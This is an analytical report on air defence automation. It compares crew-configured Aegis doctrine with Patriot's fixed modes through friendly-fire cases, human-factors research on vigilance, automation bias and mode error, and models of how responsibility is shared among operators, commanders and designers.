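In July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as a climbing civilian airliner. The crew did not act on this information. They reported a descending military aircraft, and the ship fired in self-defence because of that report. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as the opposite of the Patriot losses, in which crews believed a system that was wrong.

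Their version is a brief, second-hand summary that has not been checked against the Navy's investigation, so its claims about what the displays showed are provisional. It leaves out which console displayed the altitude, whether the people advising the captain could see it, and whether any automatic doctrine was active. It attributes the shot to the crew's mistaken reports, which suggests that a person ordered it but does not rule out an active doctrine statement.

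The word "identified" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that an Identification doctrine statement had labelled the track as an airliner and the crew disregarded the label, or only that the correct transponder code and altitude were available to anyone who looked for them. In the second case, the crew had not benefited from a tool that could have labelled the track for them. In either case, the ability to write identification rules did not prevent the shootdown.

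A Patriot-style interface might have done better if its software had read the same information correctly. A climbing airliner would have given it no grounds to propose an engagement in semi-automatic mode or to fire in automatic mode. Officers convinced that a fighter was attacking could still have tried to override it, and an interface that let them fire on their own judgement would not have stopped them. Greater reliance on software might have protected flight 655, but similar reliance contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

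Such a result would be stronger evidence about the level of automation than about who wrote the rules. A mission-configured system could provide the same safeguard if its crew had a rule for identifying airliners and requiring an extra check before anyone fired at one. Stress and poor communication would affect a crew under either design, although a display that clearly showed an aircraft climbing might make someone less likely to report that it was descending.

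### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles in the Red Sea at F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. One missile hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed within one or two plane lengths of a second jet. The ship also tracked a third aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

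The Gettysburg was responsible for coordinating the air defence of the carrier's strike group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group. It took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing at ships in the area. These details come from the Navy's investigation, as reported in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthis retaliated with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

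The ship had poor information about the aircraft around it. Its IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, sometimes displaying old returns, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it was down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead had faults too.

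The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They had the two jets tagged as "unknown" and mistook them for cruise missiles. After the first launch, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, who oversaw the group's operations, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone also reports that people ignored or failed to hear other calls to stop.

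The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain was wrong to fire, given all the information available to him. They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shot but did not speak up forcefully enough. A public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites poor cohesion across the group and too little time training together. It does not mention the IFF faults, although a Navy official told reporters that the software problem behind them affected ships across the fleet. The Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

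The public accounts describe a captain's decision to shoot. They leave out whether Aegis was in an automatic mode or whether a doctrine statement had prepared the engagement, and the published investigation is heavily redacted. An active Auto SM statement, for example, could have flagged the jets to the captain as threats while leaving the decision to him.

A fixed-mode interface would probably not have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown. In semi-automatic mode, the system would have required the same approval that the captain gave. In automatic mode, it would have relied on the same faulty IFF and incomplete data, and might have fired without approval.

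A rule that only blocked automatic fire along the approach to the carrier would not have stopped a captain from ordering a launch himself. The crew could have made better use of a mission-configured system by writing a rule that labelled aircraft on that approach as probable friends, but they would have needed to know the carrier's recovery plans. If they believed the last jet had landed, they might have switched the rule off.

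The Gettysburg shootdown also weakens the contrast that Kahn and colleagues had drawn a month earlier, in November 2024, between an Army biased towards its system and a Navy biased towards its people. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found the cruiser's crew relied too heavily on information from the ship's technology. The sailors on watch assumed that their IFF equipment was working, although the Navy had warned in a 1991 training manual that such equipment could fail.

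### The 2026 shootdown over Kuwait

In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which had been facing Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected.

Reports then differed on which weapon was used. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. But according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, people familiar with the incident believed that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed a similar account from the *Wall Street Journal* and described it as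 consistent with the damage to one of the aircraft. None of these reports is based on a published inquiry. If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, the incident is not evidence about Patriot. Even if a Patriot launch were confirmed, comparing the incident with the other cases would require a record of the system's mode and the crew's actions.

### What four cases can support

As far as the accounts show, people decided to fire three of the four shots, and only the F-18 in 2003 was lost to an automatic launch. Limits on automatic fire would not have applied directly to the other three. Identification rules could still have affected them, because a person deciding whether to fire relies on the symbol or label on the screen. The freedom to adjust identification criteria may therefore matter more for preventing these errors than the freedom to adjust firing conditions.

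The cases cannot establish which design has the lower error rate. For Patriot in 2003, Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. He calls all 11 ballistic missile engagements, although the battery fired at the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. His total fits the task force's figures. Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system* reports that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the two aircraft bring the total to 11. Sources count two or three friendly-fire incidents. The third, reported in Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, was an American fighter's attack on a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it.

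Two errors in 11 engagements is 18 per cent, but a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. If the engagements had been independent trials under constant conditions, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The engagements were not independent, because commanders changed their procedures after the loss of the Tornado, and the new procedure contributed to the loss of the F-18. The 11 engagements also exclude every friendly aircraft that a Patriot crew tracked and correctly did not fire on.

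There is no comparable total for Aegis. The Navy had sent more than 30 warships into sustained combat around the Red Sea, and Air Force Times cites more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces before the Gettysburg shootdown. Neither number measures how often Aegis crews fired, how often they used automatic doctrine, or how many friendly aircraft they nearly hit. Patriot near misses may also go unrecorded. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War.

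The crews' tasks differed too. The Patriot batteries were defending ground forces against missiles that left little time to decide, whereas the Vincennes was fighting other ships when an airliner approached. The Gettysburg was protecting a carrier while its aircraft returned. Both services also changed their equipment over the years, so the Gettysburg in 2024 had a different version of Aegis from the one on the Vincennes in 1988.

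Training is the hardest factor to separate from the interface. After 2003 the Army added scenarios like the two shootdowns to its Patriot courses, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. He blames short training and crews that rotate out of their jobs too soon. The errors could also occur because the interface gives operators too few ways to handle an unfamiliar case. To test both explanations, researchers would need to present the same surprises to crews with the same training on each type of interface.

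## How does each design affect an operator's attention?

Aegis and Patriot both use supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when needed, without steering it directly. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a review of air defence automation for the Army Research Laboratory, lists five jobs that the engineer Thomas Sheridan assigned to supervisors: planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience. An Aegis crew that writes doctrine statements does some planning and teaching before the watch begins. Patriot's designers did most of the teaching years earlier. Once the watch starts, both crews have to monitor and intervene, and people are not very good at either.

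A mission-configured design would help if operators monitored better after planning the mission and teaching the system. Most of the evidence comes from simulations of drones and robots, often with civilian participants, and much of it is more than ten years old.

### Vigilance on a quiet watch

Air defence crews can go for hours without seeing anything hostile. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long, uneventful watches affect attention. He asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps, and to respond when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half hour, and about one in four after that.

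Later research found much the same limit. According to a 1982 review of vigilance studies cited by Hawley and colleagues, even highly motivated operators find it hard to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Designers often respond by making operators keep a log, but operators can fill it in without thinking about what the entries mean.

Neither interface solves this problem. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has nothing to approve until the system proposes an engagement, and on a quiet watch it proposes none. An Aegis crew can make its own watch quieter with doctrine statements that label airliners and remove clutter. The sailors then have fewer routine events to handle but also fewer irrelevant tracks to search through, so their attention could improve or worsen. Relieving operators more often would help under both designs, but it requires more sailors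 or soldiers.

### Slow recovery after being out of the loop

An operator who notices a problem still has to work out what is going on. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how automation affects this step. Their participants made navigation decisions with one of five levels of help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices. The levels ranged from no help to a system that decided by itself. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide alone.

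Participants who understood the situation poorly took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control during the automated phase lost less of their understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people who watch a program decide do not work through the information as they would if they were deciding themselves.

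A later experiment points to a possible weakness in mission-configured design. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people performed a simulated control task while software took over different parts of it, such as generating options, choosing one, or carrying it out. Automating the last part improved performance while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered worse. An Aegis crew with an automatic-fire statement is in a similar position, because it chose the response beforehand and left the system to carry it out. If the result applies to air defence, the crew would recover worse from a failure than if it had been carrying out the response itself, even though it wrote the rule.

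Semi-automatic mode keeps a person involved in carrying out each engagement, but the time an operator needs to catch up still reduces the time available to decide, about 53 seconds in the worked example above.

Hawley and colleagues warn that operators who rarely control a system by hand gradually lose the skill, and they recommend regular simulator sessions. However, these sessions can cover only the faults that someone has anticipated.

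### Automation bias

An operator who is alert and well informed may still accept a wrong answer from the machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aeroplanes and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds and could see only some of the aircraft's features.

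In most test rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, measured by a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more learn when to question it. Participants who were better at the task also switched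 less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

These percentages do not measure automation bias directly, because switching was the right decision whenever the participant was wrong and the adviser was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than a coin toss, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser who seemed competent.

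The experiment also differs from a Patriot engagement because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado saw the missile symbol first. A label is probably harder to doubt when you have not already formed your own opinion.

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. Military training seems to be such a reason, because it can teach people to trust a system or to question it. Before 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews to trust theirs.

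The results are better evidence about training than about interfaces, because nobody in the experiment could adjust the adviser. Writing rules might reduce automation bias, since a person who has to choose a speed threshold learns that the system judges tracks by speed. But writing rules might also give crews just enough knowledge to become overconfident, like the people in the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

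### Mode error and USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain noticed at 5:19 a.m. that the helmsman was having trouble steering and adjusting the engines at the same time. He ordered the crew to divide the work, with the helmsman steering and a second sailor, the lee helmsman, controlling the throttles.

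While transferring the throttles, the sailors accidentally sent steering to the lee helmsman's console as well. They also unlinked the two throttles, so the engines on each side no longer changed speed together. The helmsman believed the ship had lost steering. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, explained in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that steering was available throughout. The destroyer turned to port, into the tanker's path, and the ships collided at 5:24. The collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48, according to the board's full report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

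This was a mode error in two respects. The helmsman's inputs would have been right if his console had still had control. The crew was also running the steering system in backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against transferring control by accident, so the same slip on the touchscreen might have done nothing in a different mode.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was a lack of effective Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. According to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker, the ship's written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations. Naval Technology quotes the board's conclusion that training had not ensured the crew could perform this basic task. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided* reported that several watchkeepers were also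 severely fatigued.

But the board also found that the design of the touchscreen controls had made the errors more likely. Professional Mariner reports that in August 2019 Navy officials announced a return to mechanical controls on destroyers, starting in summer 2020. Most sailors in a Navy survey had asked for something similar.

The flexible interface on the McCain's bridge contributed to the collision. The crew could move steering and throttles from one console to another, so sailors had to keep track of where each control was. The board also criticised the decision to rearrange critical controls while other ships were close by. An air defence crew that rewrites its doctrine statements during an attack would take a similar risk.

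Each setting that a crew can turn on or off separately doubles the number of possible combinations. Patriot's two switches allow four combinations, while six doctrine statements allow 64. Everyone on watch needs to know which combination is active, and the display has to make that obvious, but nobody needs to memorise all 64.

Operators can also make mode errors when they type numbers into a system. A presentation by SA Technologies, a human factors firm, lists the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992 as a possible case. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. A sailor entering a range or speed limit in a doctrine statement could make the same kind of mistake hours before the system applied the rule.

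Heath Ruff and Gloria Calhoun ran a series of drone simulations for the US Air Force Research Laboratory between 2008 and 2013. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes one experiment in which participants assigned new tasks to several drones and then changed the drones' routes. Each job had either a low or a high level of automation, and participants finished both jobs faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. A follow-up with a heavier workload produced further evidence of mode errors.

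Ruff and Calhoun warn that making detailed adjustments to automation during a mission could cancel out its benefits. This counts against one of the main attractions of Aegis, which is that a team can finely divide the work between itself and the software. A team that does so has deliberately chosen a mixed system, and has to remember which tasks the software handles and which it handles itself.

### Does setting the rules keep people engaged?

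Researchers have long hoped that giving operators more say over automation would improve their attention. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's limitations to designers fixing its type and level in advance. It describes an alternative called adaptable automation, in which the operator can change the level at any time, as a pilot does with an autopilot. In adaptive automation, the system itself makes the changes, for example when the operator's performance drops.

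A delegation interface goes further than a choice of levels by letting a person assign tasks to automation and decide how detailed the instructions are and what limits apply, much as a manager might give one employee a broad goal and another exact instructions. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argued in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* that this flexibility could improve situation awareness, balance workload and help people rely on automation more accurately. There was little evidence at the time. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a company developing such interfaces, acknowledged that little research existed on people supervising unmanned vehicles.

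The best-known experiments used RoboFlag, a computer game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), participants supervised up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents. They could call "plays" (ready-made automated behaviours), steer robots by setting waypoints on a map, or do both.

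In the first of three experiments, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, participants performed better when they could use both plays and waypoints than when they had only one, but their workload rose slightly. The third experiment compared eight interfaces that varied in how much detail participants could specify and whether they could command robots singly or in groups. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

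That last result matters for air defence because a crew most needs help during an attack by many missiles. Choosing how to delegate adds a task, and participants with eight robots may not have had enough time for it. A computer model of the same eight interfaces also predicted a high workload for an interface that left both choices to the operator, especially with eight robots.

RoboFlag measured whether people won, how fast they won and how busy they felt. It did not test whether they would notice a rare event after hours of inactivity, and players in a short, busy game have little chance to become bored. The designers had also written the plays. Participants chose and combined behaviours but did not set the conditions that triggered them, so they had less control than the author of a doctrine statement.

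Calhoun and her colleagues came closer to measuring attention. In one simulation, participants supervised several drones. In one arrangement, they could change the automation level of an image analysis task whenever they liked, and in the other, the software changed it according to their performance. When participants controlled the level themselves, they did slightly better on a separate task, detecting changes on the display, but took slightly longer to analyse the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating may have kept people alert to unexpected events.

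This is the most direct evidence for the engagement hypothesis, but it is weak. The difference was small, and the experiment compared control by the operator with control by the software. It did not test a level that a designer had fixed permanently.

Participants chose a level of automation and did not write any rules. The highly extraverted ones tended to choose the highest level, which needed a response only if they wanted to veto its recommendation. Less extraverted participants tended to choose a medium level, which needed their consent before it acted. These levels are close to automatic and semi-automatic mode, so the experiment in effect gave people a mode switch like the one Patriot crews already have, and we can learn little from it about doctrine statements. It does show that two people may use the same interface very differently, which is one reason commanders issue orders about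 modes.

Another possibility is that any change in the automation makes operators more alert, whoever makes it. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared a group whose automation level changed with performance and a group whose level changed with elapsed time. The two groups performed about equally well, which is consistent with a benefit from change itself. However, the performance group also had more changes, and 24 participants are too few for a firm conclusion. The experimenters recommended a follow-up that matched the changes between groups.

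Letting operators choose their own settings does not always help them. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues studied how much a system should reveal about its workings. People used the automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but they were no more accurate when they could choose the level of transparency than when it was fixed. For some parts of an interface, a well-chosen fixed setting may therefore be enough.

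Recent work has not filled the gap. Johnson (*Teaming With Technology*, 2025) combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 in industrially relevant settings and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. She also found risks when the system switched at bad moments or without making clear why. She studied how work is reallocated between people and machines during a task, which differs from writing rules beforehand.

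### One commander and a hundred robots

The closest thing to a field test of a configured system is OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Teams used swarms of small drones and ground vehicles to search mock towns at Army training sites. Printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs, and the robots "neutralised" targets by radio. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

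Before each mission, the team used planning software to build a plan in several phases, and could test and refine the plan in a simulator. During the mission, a swarm commander wearing a virtual reality headset loaded the plan and ran all or part of it. The commander could also give new orders, such as surveying a building, and let the software pick suitable robots nearby. Drones with low batteries could swap places with fresh ones automatically.

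Adams and colleagues estimated the workload of the team's two commanders with an algorithm that combined recorded measurements of cognitive, speech, auditory and physical load with modelled values for visual load. The algorithm classed about 390 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.2 per cent) as overload. They write in their abstract that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently", which is consistent with this figure if the crossings were common but short.

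The paper's answer to the question in its title is an emphatic yes, and the evidence supports that for two trained people in a demanding exercise. But an acceptable workload does not guarantee good attention, since a commander who is comfortable with the workload could still fail to notice that one group of robots was searching the wrong building. The exercise also had no comparison group using a fixed-mode interface, so it cannot show how much the planning helped.

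Other teams organised the work differently. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided it among five roles, including a commander who set objectives and adjusted the plan, and a separate operator who commanded the swarm directly. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system that let users mark areas of interest on a tablet for the swarm to search without constant supervision. Its developers still planned to test how this affected the user's mental load.

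Results for smaller systems are mixed. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that operators who called plays could effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* (McGuire and Monarrez, 2021) found that five of six operators violated airspace limits when they managed more than one ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. What the automation can do and how well it presents information probably matter at least as much as the number of vehicles. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines a further complication, swarms that grow and shrink during a mission.

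### What configuring costs

Configuring a weapon takes time. The OFFSET team could plan and simulate before its robots left the ground, but a ship's crew may have to revise the weapon's rules at the end of a long watch, after receiving new intelligence that the enemy has changed tactics.

Configuring a mission can take little attention when the interface is good and the task is simple. Ruff and Calhoun describe a tool that let operators draw a drone's future path by bending a line on a map with a stick and throttle. People typically needed less than a minute to draw a complex path, and the researchers estimated that this took 90 per cent less attention than flying it by hand. Operators can easily check a path on a map by eye, but a rule about speed, bearing and altitude is harder to check because its author has to imagine every aircraft that might satisfy it.

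Hawley and colleagues point out that automation moves human error to a higher level, where the consequences can be greater. An operator who writes a bad rule endangers every aircraft that meets its conditions, whereas misjudging one track in semi-automatic mode endangers only that aircraft. Designers of fixed-mode systems can make the same mistake on a larger scale, as they did with Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, but they have years to test their logic, while a watch team may have one evening.

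People may also stop paying attention once the rules are running, though not always. In an early experiment in the Air Force series, participants took longer over routing when automation was high because they spent time checking an aid they knew was imperfect. In a later experiment, participants with highly automated routing missed an error that came after a run of correct results. Those who did more of the routing themselves were less affected by the aid's reliability. The same would probably apply to doctrine statements, so a rule that has worked for weeks would get the least scrutiny, including from the person who wrote it.

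### Engagement before and during a mission

Writing rules engages people while they are writing. The experiments cannot show how long this effect lasts, because participants in RoboFlag and in Calhoun's simulations chose and revised their settings during the mission. Any benefit could have come from understanding the automation better or from having something to do. An Aegis watch team that wrote its rules the evening before would have the better understanding, but not the activity during the watch.

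That advantage could still help when an Aegis-style system fires at an unexpected track, because the person who wrote the rule can probably work out why faster than someone who has never seen the logic. But knowing the rule does not make anyone look at the screen in the third hour of a quiet watch. A mission-configured design therefore most likely helps operators diagnose a problem once somebody has noticed it, but does little to change the chance that anybody notices.

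Even this benefit depends on who is on duty. A sailor who takes over at midnight inherits rules that colleagues wrote. Unless the outgoing watch explains them, the sailor knows no more about those rules than a Patriot operator knows about the designers' logic. Training could give the Patriot operator much of the same benefit without a new interface. Hawley and colleagues cite advice that training should cover how reliable a system is, what causes its failures and which situations make them more likely.

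A navy could try to keep operators attentive during the mission by requiring each new watch to review the active rules and confirm or change them. This would give operators a reason to think about the automation every few hours and would catch some outdated rules. The crew would also change a live weapon's settings more often, so they would need to choose a quiet moment and make sure everyone on watch knew what had changed.

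## Who answers for the outcome under each design?

A sailor who takes over an Aegis console may be supervising rules that somebody else wrote. If one of those rules made the ship fire at an airliner, responsibility could involve the sailor who did not stop the shot, the officer who wrote the rule, the captain who let it stand, and the engineers who decided what a rule could contain. If a Patriot battery made the same mistake in automatic mode, nobody on site would have written the rule, so an inquiry would have to look further back, to the designers and the officials who accepted their work.

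Each of these people might be responsible in one sense and not in another. Causal responsibility is the difference a person made to what happened, and moral responsibility is whether the person deserves blame for it. Legal responsibility includes the criminal liability of individuals, the liability of commanders for their subordinates' crimes, and the responsibility of states for breaches of international law. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, point out that someone can carry full legal responsibility for harm they did very little to cause.

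There is wide agreement that humans must remain responsible for autonomous weapons, since a court cannot hold a machine to account. But SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that the policy debate has included little discussion of how to hold people responsible in practice.

### The operator's share of an outcome

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, developed the Responsibility Quantification model (ResQu) so that a designer could calculate a human's causal responsibility before anyone uses a system. The model measures how much of the outcome an observer still could not predict after learning everything the machine did, and it attributes that remainder to the human.

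The model measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy, written H, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. The operator's share of an outcome Z is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Y is everything the machine contributes: the data it collects, its analysis of them and the action it selects. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome Z, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The share is 0 if Y fully determines Z and 1 if Z does not depend on Y.

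For a weapon, Z is whether the system engages a track, and Y is whether the machine classified that track as a target. In an invented example, the machine recommends "fire" for half of tracks and "hold" for the rest. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty about Z remains once Y is known, so the operator's share is 0.

Another operator departs from the recommendation 10 per cent of the time, equally often in each direction. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty about whether the weapon fires is −(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9), or about 0.47 bits. The weapon fires at half of all tracks, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the operator's share is 0.47.

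The same formula gives these results for other invented operators:

| Operator's behaviour | Uncertainty left (bits) | Total uncertainty (bits) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Departs from it 10% of the time, in both directions | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Rejects 10% of "fire" recommendations, never fires against a "hold" | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Does the same, but the machine recommends "fire" for only 1 track in 100 | 0.005 | 0.074 | 0.06 |
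| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The operator with a share of 0.06 probably most resembles an air defence operator. If all the tracks this operator rejected were friendly aircraft, the operator saved every one of them and still has a tiny share, because the measure averages over many tracks that nobody would have fired at. A high share is not evidence of good judgement, since the coin-tosser has a share of 1. Douer and Meyer exclude coin-tossers from their calculations by assuming a rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is and has some independent information.

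Under those assumptions, the human's share depends mainly on whether the human or the machine is better at telling targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer score this ability as the number of standard deviations between the average target and the average non-target on the detector's scale. When the machine's score was more than double the human's, the human's share fell below 20 per cent, and when it was more than triple, the share was close to 0. When the scores were equal, the share was 40 to 60 per cent if both were good detectors and 60 to 80 per cent if both were poor. A person authorised to refuse every shot can therefore have almost no effect on which shots the weapon takes.

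Douer and Meyer also found that an operator who must approve each engagement can have the same share of responsibility as one who can only veto it, because both make a decision and their model ignores time. This would not hold for a Patriot operator who runs out of time, because the system fires without a response in veto mode but holds fire in approval mode.

Another of their results bears on who sets the rules. A machine needs a threshold for calling something a target, and the right threshold depends on how bad a wrong shot is compared with a missed target. An operator who weighs those errors very differently from the designers has good reason to rely on the machine less. When the machine was three times as good at detection as the human, the human's share was under 10 per cent if their thresholds were similar, but 40 to 50 per cent if the thresholds differed more than tenfold.

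By this measure, oddly, a crew that configures its weapon better is less responsible at the console for what the weapon does. An Aegis crew can write rules that match its own view of the risks. It then has less reason to overrule them, so its measured share of responsibility during the watch falls. A Patriot crew that disagrees with the designers' thresholds has more reason to overrule the system, so its share rises.

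The percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from observing weapon crews. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked whether a model of how people should rely on a machine also predicts how they actually rely on it, and they consider their first experiment evidence that it can. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applied the model only to a simple automated system with a single type of failure.

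### Counting a rule that the crew wrote

Douer and Meyer describe the threshold as programmed into the machine and do not discuss rules that an operator wrote beforehand. If their formula is applied literally, such a rule belongs to Y. Once the watch team has activated an automatic-fire statement, the machine's output determines the outcome unless someone intervenes. The team's share is then 0, the same as that of a Patriot crew in automatic mode, so the model does not distinguish between the designs.

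An analyst could instead count the rule as part of the human contribution. Suppose half of all fast incoming tracks fly low and half fly high. Each evening the watch team is equally likely to write its statement with or without the altitude ceiling from the worked example above. The ship fires at every low track, but fires at a high one only if the team left out the ceiling. Someone who knows a track's altitude but not the rule is certain that the ship will fire at a low track and has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will fire at a high one, an average of 0.5 bits. The ship fires at three-quarters of all tracks, so someone who knows neither the altitude nor the rule has about 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The team's share is 0.5 divided by 0.81, or about 0.62.

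The second method is more sensible, because the team chose the rule. But it fails if the team writes the same rule every evening, because the rule then adds no uncertainty and the team's share drops to 0, however bad the rule is. The designers of Patriot's logic would also get 0, because their logic does not vary from one engagement to the next. ResQu measures variation, so it cannot assign responsibility for rules or logic that never change. It also assumes that the system's statistics stay the same over time, which is false of a crew that keeps revising its rules. For changing systems, Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times.

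A different measure works better for a single accident. Each person's score is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's choice to decide the outcome. Douer and Meyer reject this measure for design work because it looks back at one known event, but an inquiry also looks back at one known event.

For the 2003 loss of the Navy F-18, the tactical director scores 1, because the launchers would have stayed on standby without his order. Whoever put the batteries in automatic mode also scores 1. If two batteries had launchers ready at the same time, each crew would score one half, because holding back one launcher would have left the other free to fire.

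These scores need not add up to 1. An officer who writes a bad rule can be fully responsible for the result without reducing the responsibility of the sailor who could have stopped the shot. A reader who had only ResQu could easily assume that any share of responsibility the designer takes reduces the operator's.

### Blame when nobody foresaw the shot

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the basic conditions for moral responsibility: the person was free to decide, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. Someone who caused harm under coercion, or who could not have known what would happen, therefore has an excuse.

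The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can predict what it will do after it has learned from experience, so it seems unfair to blame either. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He argued that the programmer cannot foresee the choices of a truly independent system, the commander does not make those choices, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

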